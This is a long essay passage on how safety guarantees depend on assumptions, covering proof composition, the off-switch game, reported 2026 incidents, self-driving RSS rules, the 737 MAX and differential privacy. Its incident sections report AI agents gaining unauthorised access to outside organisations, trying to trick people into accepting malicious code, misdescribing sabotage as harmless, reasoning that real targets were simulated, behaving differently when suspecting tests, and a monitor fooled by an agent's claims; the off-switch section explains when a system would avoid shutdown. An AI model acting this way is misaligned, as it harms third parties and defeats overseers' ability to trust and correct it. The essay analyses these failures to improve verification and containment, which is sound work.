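A regulator that accepts a developer's proof, or a company that builds on another's verified component, relies on someone else's work. Ammann writes in ARIA's revised thesis that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". This is right about institutions, because if a regulator sets a proof aside when it can't tell what the proof covers, the proof doesn't affect the regulator's decision. It is too strong as a general claim, since a proof that nobody trusts may still prevent a crash.

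The receiver first needs to know that the proof is about the system they are dealing with. If they have a copy of the program, a cryptographic fingerprint is enough to confirm this. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and in practice it changes if the file changes. A customer who reaches an AI system over the internet has no file to check. For this case, Ammann points to confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data during processing and can also attest to which program is running.

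The two parties' assumptions also have to fit together. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its brakes slow a car at 8 m/s² on dry roads if the car weighs no more than 1,500 kg. A carmaker uses the figure in its own proof for a car that weighs 1,900 kg with passengers. Each proof may be valid, but the carmaker can't combine them. If *A* is the set of situations the supplier's guarantee covers and *B* is the set the carmaker wants to cover, the combination works only if

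*B is contained in A*

A computer can check whether the carmaker's set of roads falls within the supplier's if both sets are written in the same formal language and both companies use the terms in the same way. If the supplier's "dry" means no standing water and the carmaker's means no moisture at all, every road the carmaker calls dry also meets the supplier's definition, so the difference is harmless. If the definitions are reversed, the formulas still match, but the carmaker's guarantee covers damp roads that the supplier's does not.

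Secrecy is a further obstacle. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they have a valid proof without revealing it. A developer could use one to convince a regulator that secret code meets a public specification. The regulator would still need to read the statement being proved, including the world model, because a hidden assumption might be false or absurd. The technique would not have solved METR's problem either, because much of the case for Anthropic's assumptions is empirical. Cryptography can't show that a survey used the right question or that a monitor would catch a clever evasion. The public has to rely on a trusted reviewer with access to assess that kind of evidence.

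Finally, people who rely on a guarantee have to be told when one of its assumptions fails. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in the filters meant to block dangerous chemical and biological answers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it retroactively worsened one of its risk ratings. Anyone who had relied on the earlier rating needed that news far more than they needed a better argument. A guarantee that other organisations build on should therefore state who will report such failures and how soon.

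### A model set from the regulator or from the developer?

A regulator can remove much of this difficulty by publishing a model set that every developer must cover. Everyone then knows what a guarantee means, and a developer can't win approval by assuming favorable conditions. The drawback is that one set has to serve many products.

Suppose the rule requires manufacturers to assume that every car brakes at 5 m/s² in the wet, which limits its speed to 17.6 m/s when obstacles come into view at 40 m. A manufacturer whose tyres reliably achieve 7 m/s² could safely let its cars drive at 20.4 m/s. The rule doesn't allow them the extra speed, so the manufacturer may stop paying for better tyres. If manufacturers instead choose their own figures, one of them may measure 7 m/s² in light rain and use that figure for all wet roads. On a road that allows only 5 m/s², its car would hit the obstacle at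 about 11 m/s.

Official models also go out of date. The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure computation rather than danger, and as training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. Developers also know exactly what to prepare for when a test is fixed. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

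Developers know their systems better and can update a model set in days, but they also benefit from leaving things out. A regulator that accepts their assumptions about people, as in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, may accept a serious error with them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold may be an honest improvement, but when a company changes a threshold it is measured against, outsiders have to check the old threshold as well as the new one.

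An outside reviewer can use its own world model instead of grading the developer's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes one assessment of the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Describing the danger the same way for all four companies makes it harder for any of them to look safe by defining it narrowly, though METR still needed all four to take part.

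The regulator's set works best as a minimum for measurable hazards, such as wet roads. Its mistakes are public, so manufacturers have reason to complain if it is too strict, and injured people have reason to complain if it is too lax. A developer's omission may go unnoticed until it hurts someone. For newer hazards such as misalignment, no regulator has good enough figures to prescribe a set, so the developer will have to write the first version.

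A regulator who doubts that version can test it without a complete world model of its own. It could tell the developer to assume Claim 1 is false, redo the calculation and explain what would then prevent harm. If the only remaining answer is that the AI system is too weak to succeed, any approval should expire when a more capable system replaces it.

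## When the AI system acts on a different picture of its situation

Developers, regulators and reviewers can write down their assumptions and compare them. An AI system also acts on some picture of its surroundings, but even if it lists its assumptions when asked, nobody can be sure that it acts on them. Some guarantees depend on this picture even though the people who wrote them never intended that.

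A specification for a chatbot that answers medical questions could require that it never give harmful advice, or only that it never give advice it believes is harmful. If the chatbot learned an outdated dose for a drug, and a patient falls ill after taking the dose it recommended, it has violated the first requirement but not the second. A chatbot that knew no medicine at all would always meet the second requirement, because it would never believe that any advice was harmful.

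The second specification still rules out deliberate deception and sabotage, and it doesn't require a world model of every patient's body. But it is stated in terms of the chatbot's own world model, so a verifier has to find out what the chatbot believes. To check the first specification, a hospital could count the patients who came to harm.

### Reading a belief

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why it is hard to find out what an AI system knows. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond, and a thief who might tamper with the camera. The developer trains a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the guard's internal state. But the developer can grade the answers only when people know the truth.

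A reporter that translates the guard's information about the diamond would get a perfect score, and so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, which is when the developer needs the reporter.

The guard's concepts may also differ from ours. The software in the braking car might track only how much the tyres slip, which increases on wet roads, on gravel and with worn tread. The question "does the car believe the road is wet?" would then have no clear answer, even if the car always braked correctly.

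### The off-switch game

An AI system's beliefs can be false even if we have perfect access to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a guarantee with this weakness. In the game, an AI system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or switch the system off. The system aims to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are.

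Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, with equal odds, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so deferring to the human is worth 5 on average. With such a human, deferring is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be good or bad. The result is appealing because the system leaves its off switch alone without any rule that forbids touching it.

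The result changes if the human can make mistakes. Let *p* be the system's probability that the action is good, and *q* its probability that the human decides wrongly. Then

*value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10*

*value of deferring = 10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q = 10(p − q)*

Deferring is worth more than acting only if *q* is less than 1 − *p*, so the system defers only if it estimates that the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it assigns a 99% probability to the action being good and a 5% probability to the human making a mistake, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts.

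That is the right choice if the 99% is accurate. But *p* and *q* are the system's own estimates. Suppose an outside observer knows that only 80% of the actions the system is this sure about turn out well.

| Whose figures | Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Outside observer | 80% | 6.0 | 7.5 |

When a developer promises that the system will defer whenever deferring is better, the promise is true in the system's world model but false in the observer's. This matters because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the system is wrong.

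Ryan Carey (2018) made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL is a theory in which an AI system learns what a person wants by interacting with them. An order to stop influences such a system only if it gives the system information about which actions are good. Carey constructed examples in which a programmer's error in the list of possible goals removes that influence. If the programmer forgets to include harm to bystanders, for instance, the system can't interpret the order as a warning about bystanders and may attribute it to human error. Like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, this approach needs the truth to be among the possibilities the system considers.

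Carey suggested looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later defined such a requirement. Roughly, the system has to stop when someone tells it to, stopping has to be safe, and the system must not interfere with the person's ability to notice when to give the order. None of these conditions mentions what the system thinks of the order, but a developer still has to show that a trained system meets them.

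Better beliefs would not be enough to ensure that an AI system defers to a human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the system knows. They found that even with a perfectly rational human, the best strategy sometimes has the system avoid the off switch. Letting the human and the system exchange a limited amount of information can even make the system defer less often.

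### Four incidents on a network that should have been closed

In 2026, AI systems that were wrong about their situation, or gave a false account of it, reached real computers. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In all four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and in some it took or changed data.

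On 30 July, Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. On that account, Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation, and Claude did often call the internet simulated in its written reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic listed motivated reasoning among the causes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the first account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

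The worst case involved Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result it had received from the network, without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. So it could recognise the real internet but mostly did not do so during the incident.

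Its answers also depended on when and how researchers asked. When they paused the record shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By the time it carried out the plan, almost none did. It acknowledged harm 27% of the time when promised that the operators would not read the answer, compared with 13% without that promise. Tools that inspect the system's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic treats these as inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

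There may be no single belief behind all these answers. If so, a specification such as "never attacks a system it believes is real" has no definite meaning for Mythos 5, and better tools for reading beliefs would not give it one.

### What changed the systems' behaviour

Anthropic also tested which beliefs affected what the systems did. It edited the record at a chosen point, reran the AI system from there, and compared the results.

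| AI system | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet | It never went ahead by the original route; in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | It accessed the company's site in 67% of reruns, against 69% before |
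| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | It accessed the site in 23% of reruns, mostly only to read |
| Internal research system | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It backed off every time, against 5.5% before |

Opus 4.7 had a different picture from Mythos 5. It knew it was dealing with a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. A rule against attacking anything the system believes is real would have forbidden what Opus 4.7 did, but a rule against attacking anything it believes is off limits would have allowed most of it.

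Telling the systems the rules helped only briefly. A reminder that only the named machines were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when three of the system's own turns came in between. A developer who relies on an instruction given at the start of a 30-hour task is assuming that the system will still follow it hours later.

Giving the AI system an option to end a broken task without penalty worked better. The internal research system had gone looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. When researchers added the option, the system took it every time within four turns of finding the machine gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command to stop didn't work.

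Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the system reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. If that reasoning is taken at face value, all these runs complied with the guarantee "never harms anyone it believes is real".

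The newer systems were at least right that the exercise was a simulation. Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. They are better evidence of how Mythos 5 differs from its successors than of how often any of them would cause harm in ordinary use.

The same problem can affect the safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident because it treated the system's claim that everything was simulated as true.

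### When the internet was on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026 for a different reason. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had given the AI systems internet access to let them download tools and show their full abilities. They had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The institute tested seven AI systems and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. They included attempts to trick people into accepting harmful code. A human reviewer refused the most serious attempt, and the institute found no resulting harm.

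In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluators were wrong about the network, which a technician could have discovered by trying to open a web page from the test machine. UK AISI was right about the network but misjudged the AI systems, an error that inspecting the network would not have exposed. Its staff had not foreseen that an agent would use the connection against people, and they had not forbidden this because it was unclear whether systems with alignment training needed such an instruction.

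Some of the institute's instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. Mistakes like this probably made things worse, but in other runs agents had everything they needed and still went out of bounds.

In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues compared what the AI systems did with what they said when asked (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started with the summary of its own earlier work that Mythos 5 had just before its most serious action, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the system continue, with simulated responses, or asked it a direct question.

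After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued in every run. A verifier who had asked it about the target would have recorded the correct belief but wrongly predicted that it would stop. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven systems in this comparison often went ahead in conditions where they answered that doing so would hurt real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three systems. Even a careful verifier could therefore get different results from two reasonable questions.

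The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the systems gave for thinking the person was simulated. One was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable systems did. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task influences what the system concludes. They suspect that training rewards such reasoning when it helps complete a task, though they had no access to the training process.

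Anthropic did have access, and its findings give this explanation limited support. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training did not seem to be strengthening the habit. But Anthropic could not tell how closely the mild forms relate to the severe one, and it found no single root cause.

An AI system's private reasoning can also differ from its public account. In other tests in 2026, UK AISI examined cases in which a system continued sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude systems. A verifier who reads only the final report learns little about the system's beliefs.

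### What awareness of being tested does to a guarantee

A developer who can't read an AI system's beliefs can test its behaviour instead. This works if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its August risk report.

An AI system that suspects its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in the real world, which makes a test overstate the danger. If it suspects that somebody is testing its alignment, it may instead behave unusually well, and the test then understates the danger. The same system can have both suspicions in a single run.

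Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in a larger evaluation of eight AI systems. They wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each system tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | AI system | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
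| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's newer systems raised it much more often and also behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two follow-ups from October differ on how to interpret this. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer systems behaved better because they recognised the test.

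Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If those runs were typical of real use, a reader could be 95% confident that its true rate was below about 1%. Now suppose that it recognised 90% of the runs as tests and behaved well in those for that reason alone. Only the other 30 runs would then be informative, and the 95% limit would rise to

*1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%*

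If the system recognised every run as a test, the results would set no limit. More runs of the same kind help only to the extent that the system fails to recognise them. No one can count the recognised runs exactly, because a system may notice a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic found some independent evidence for its explanation: adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. Training probably accounts for part of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much. Test design also affects the results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulation, but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or less of runs in UK AISI's. These figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and provoked the systems harder, but a developer could still choose whichever figure suited its safety case.

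The two zeros in the table also deserve different amounts of trust. When GPT-5.5 held back, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, so it might go further where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring, provided it would reason the same way when it did not suspect a test.

GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite distortion. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network. The figure still matters, because AI systems also form this suspicion in real use. OpenAI found signs of it in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, who advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system has said that nothing is real. An attack also violated GPT-6 Astra's instructions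 whether or not the target existed.

A reader of a safety case could ask for the test results split by whether the system mentioned a test or a simulation. If almost every run falls into one group, the reader can rely more on what the AI system cannot do, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

### What should not depend on the system's beliefs

The limits on what an AI system can reach should hold whatever the system believes. UK AISI now wants containment that does not rely on the system choosing to stay inside. Its October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), calls for test environments that prevent harm even when a system misbehaves. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network.

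Containment also relies on a world model, and that was the model that failed in Anthropic's exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which shaped what it believed, but this was not true of the network. A script that automatically tried to connect to the outside before each run, and again during it, would be a runtime monitor for that one assumption. Finding the failures afterwards took far more work. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed an incident, and a later one covered about 481 million.

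The off switch should work the same way. If a separate program cuts the power or the connection, it makes no difference whether the AI system thinks the human is mistaken. The developer then has to show that the system can't disable that program, which is a claim about the system's abilities and access.

Alarms need to rely at least partly on evidence the AI system did not write. UK AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the network, a signal that did not depend on Mythos 5's picture of what it was doing. A reassuring explanation from the system should not be enough to cancel an alarm, but its reasoning is still worth reading because it sometimes reveals a plan before the system acts.

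The system's judgement still matters with these measures in place. A coding agent that has to download and publish software can't work on a closed network. Its developer can restrict which accounts it holds and require a person to approve anything it publishes, but some harmful actions will remain possible. For those actions, the guarantee should state that safety depends on the system recognising real people and leaving them alone, and give the evidence that it does this when it doesn't suspect a test.

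## How users and operators misread a guarantee

People who rely on a guarantee may think it promises more than it does, even when developers state exactly what it depends on. Sometimes the wording encourages this mistake, and in other cases the guarantee depends on people who have never heard of it.

### A car that never causes a crash

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its cars' decisions on rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) promise that a self-driving car will never *cause* a crash. They explain that nobody can promise a car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may have others on every side and can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

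To make this precise, they turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. The car must keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, give way to drivers who wrongly take its right of way, be careful where it can't see far, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

*gap = vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/2b − u²/2B*

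Here the rear car has speed *v* and response time *t*, and the front car has speed *u*. The rear car may accelerate at up to *c* during its response time, and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at *B* or less.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with *t* = 0.5 s, *c* = 2 m/s², *b* = 8 m/s² and *B* = 10 m/s². The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 27.6 − 20, or about 17.8 m. But if the car in front is a sports car that brakes at 12 m/s², it stops in 16.7 m instead of 20 m, and the car behind needs a gap of about 21.1 m. With only 17.8 m, it hits the sports car at about 7 m/s.

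Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than *B*. A higher *B* makes this less likely but requires a longer gap, as in the earlier example of the fallen tree. With no limit on *B*, the required gap reaches 37.8 m. Because of this tradeoff, they want regulators to choose the values.

It is not obvious who caused the crash with the sports car. Under RSS, a driver is responsible if they fail to respond properly to a dangerous situation. The self-driving car kept the required gap and braked as required, so the promise that it never causes a crash still holds. But a passenger with a sore neck may well think the self-driving car was following too closely.

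Public descriptions of RSS have often left out its assumptions. In ISRAEL21c's *If autonomous and standard cars collide, who's to blame?*, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says the car cannot cause an accident "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles". Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) describes a state in which the car won't cause an accident even if other drivers are reckless. Neither mentions a limit on braking.

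Mobileye still writes on its website that RSS guarantees that "accidents will never be caused by the AV agent". On the same page, Mobileye explains that the guarantee covers the car's decisions but not its perception, which the company tries to make very reliable by other means. If the car fails to detect a lorry and drives into it, the guarantee still holds, but nearly everyone would say the car caused the crash.

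### A standard for the assumptions

Researchers have since checked part of the RSS argument by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the rules do not collide along the direction of travel. The researchers also derived monitors from the formal model to measure how well a simulation agrees with it.

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, covers such assumptions. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), a presentation about the planned standard, gives as an example the maximum braking to expect from the car in front. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) covers how to choose and validate the values. Two companies could therefore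 follow the standard but use different values of *B*.

IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A regulator can use the standard to check that a developer has considered hard braking, but still has to ask for the braking figure and the evidence behind it.

Mobileye reports that a Chinese industry alliance has approved a standard based on RSS. Vehicles using the company's own self-driving system, Mobileye Drive, hold more than 60% of Germany's valid permits for testing cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over, according to Mobileye (2026). In March 2026, Volkswagen began pre-series production of a driverless shuttle with Mobileye technology and planned to build about 500 that year (MOIA's *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology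 enters pre-series production* (2026)).

Approval by an outside body can be misread too. In May, Mobileye (2026) announced in a headline that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its "AV safety approach". According to the text below it, TÜV SÜD spent a year auditing Mobileye's safety management system (its processes, policies and division of responsibilities) and recommended it under EU rules. Someone who read only the headline might think TÜV SÜD had confirmed that the cars never cause crashes.

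### The 737 MAX and its pilots

A passenger who misunderstands RSS does not make the car less safe. The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX, however, depended on what the pilots would do.

The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which responded by moving the tail stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

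Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four of the assumptions it used:

- Pilots would easily recognise the problem and could override it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
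- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The relevant procedure was for a runaway stabiliser, in which pilots cut power to the motor that moves it. Boeing concluded that an unwanted activation was a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This rating determined how strict the system's requirements were. The guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond immediately, and the FAA approved Boeing's assumptions.

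The word "immediately" leaves the response time unspecified. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard rating also reproduced the way MCAS would move the stabiliser, but not the faulty sensor that might cause this. In a real aircraft, the same fault would make the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and would trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Airline crews would therefore have to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single one the test pilots faced.

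The safety argument relied on pilots to counteract MCAS, but most airline pilots had never heard of it before the first crash. Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving from the previous 737. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that US airlines' manuals and training omitted it as a result. A jury later acquitted one of the two.

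The sensor fault occurred on three flights.

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Corrected several nose-down movements, then cut the motor's power and adjusted the stabiliser by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Corrected more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few in full | All 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Cut the power after two movements, with the nose still too low; apparently restored it shortly before impact, after which the stabiliser moved again | All 157 people died |

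The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions, even on the flight that landed. The captain of that flight cut the power, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it again. The flight was already evidence that the assessment was wrong, but a list of accidents would not have included it. After landing, the captain reported several alerts to an engineer, and the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

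The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond correctly to a failure examine every alert that could accompany that failure. It also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely operators were to make mistakes with a particular design.

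Later investigations broadly support the NTSB. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, from October 2019, found that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were incorrect, and that the lack of information about MCAS made the crew's task harder. Investigators disagree more about the second crash. The NTSB accepted that MCAS played a part but objected that Ethiopia's 2022 final report said too little about the crew's performance. Even if the crew made mistakes, a safety assessment has to allow for the mistakes trained people make under pressure.

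The same problem arises whenever a safety case depends on a human reviewer to stop an AI system. A developer who tests the reviewer with one obvious fault at a time will learn little about how they perform with a dozen warnings on the screen.

### What people expect from a privacy guarantee

Surveys on differential privacy have measured misreadings directly. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much published data can reveal about any one person. An organisation achieves it by adding random noise, so that the results would be almost as likely without that person's data. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any possible result,

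*probability with your data ≤ e^ε × probability without your data*

and the same holds with the two swapped. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means more privacy. With *ε* = 0.5, a result that would have a 30% chance without your data has at most about a 49% chance with it.

People can't tell from the differential privacy formula who can see their original answers. In the *central* model, an organisation collects the original answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the *local* model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the organisation never has the original answers.

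*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) reports two online surveys in the United States. In the first, 1,216 people imagined being asked for their salary or medical records and chose which risks they would want to understand better before deciding whether to share them. The last column of the table below shows the percentage who chose each risk, next to what typical versions of each model allow.

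| Who might learn a person's data | Central model | Local model | People who wanted to know more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | Possible | Prevented | 60% |
| The organisation that collects it | Possible | Prevented | 55% |
| A hacker | Possible | Prevented | 52% |
| A data analyst at the organisation | Possible | Prevented | 44% |
| Someone who sees the published charts | Prevented | Prevented | 41% |
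| Police with a court order | Possible | Prevented | 40% |

The central model therefore prevents only one of the six disclosures, and most people did not ask about that one.

For the second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academics. Most did not distinguish between the central and local models. The researchers condensed them into six short descriptions and showed each of 1,208 people either one of these or none. Each person then judged whether various disclosures could happen.

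Every description raised people's expectations of at least some kinds of protection. One said that people take "almost no risk" by joining a dataset. Compared with people who read no description, its readers had 2.6 times the odds of believing that a hacker could not get their data, and 2.3 times the odds of believing that it could not be disclosed to another organisation. Both beliefs are correct in the local model but false in a typical central one. Overall, people were right about roughly half of the disclosures in the central model and fewer than half in the local one, with "I don't know" counted as wrong.

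However, none of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. The survey is therefore good evidence that descriptions create false beliefs, but not that these beliefs lead people to take risks. The first survey gives some reason to worry that they might. Among people concerned about hackers, those told there was no risk of a hack had about three times the odds of agreeing to share as those told the risk was high. All these decisions were hypothetical, and the participants were paid online workers.

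People who work with data can make the opposite mistake and undervalue a guarantee. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) watched 15 data users analyse two versions of Wikipedia's page-view figures, one protected by rounding and the other by differential privacy. Several wrongly assumed that the differentially private version must be less private because it was more useful. The study was too small to show how common this mistake is.

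### Explaining epsilon

A person who knows which model applies still needs to know roughly what *ε* means. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested ways of explaining it with 963 participants. Participants imagined that their employer was asking whether their manager supported them, and that they wanted to answer "no" but feared retaliation if the manager found out. The researchers based their calculations on the worst case, in which the manager knows that everyone else will answer "yes".

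The number of "no" answers is then 1 if the employee answers honestly and 0 if the employee doesn't take part. The company adds noise to this number before reporting it, and the manager suspects the employee if the result is above 0.5. The chance that noise alone pushes a true 0 above 0.5 is

*½ × e^(−ε/2)*

With *ε* = 0.5, the manager would suspect the employee in 39 of 100 possible reports if the employee stays out of the survey, and in 61 of 100 if the employee answers honestly. With *ε* = 4, the figures are 7 and 93, which leaves little protection.

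Some participants read these odds in words, some also saw them as rows of coloured icons, and others saw examples of the noisy numbers that the manager might receive. One further group saw no privacy protection, and another saw an existing description of differential privacy that didn't mention *ε*. The researchers asked most participants two true-or-false questions about the risk, and asked everyone whether they would share their answer.

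| Explanation | Odds of a better score, compared with sample reports | Odds of sharing, compared with the existing description |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in words | 4.7 times | More than 2 times |
| Odds in words and icons | 7.6 times | Nearly 2 times |
| Sample reports | 1 (the baseline) | Nearly 4 times |

The sample reports were the hardest to understand but made people the most willing to share. A company that chose the explanation that the most customers agreed to would therefore pick the one they understood least. Asking people how well they understood would not have been a reliable check either, because none of the three explanations made people feel significantly more confident that they understood than the existing description did.

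The comprehension questions were easier to answer with the odds, because people could read the answers almost directly from the two numbers. The experiment shows that people can use odds when they have them, but not that they understand differential privacy in general. For someone deciding whether to answer a survey, the odds may be enough. Participants also responded to the strength of the protection, becoming less willing to share as *ε* rose.

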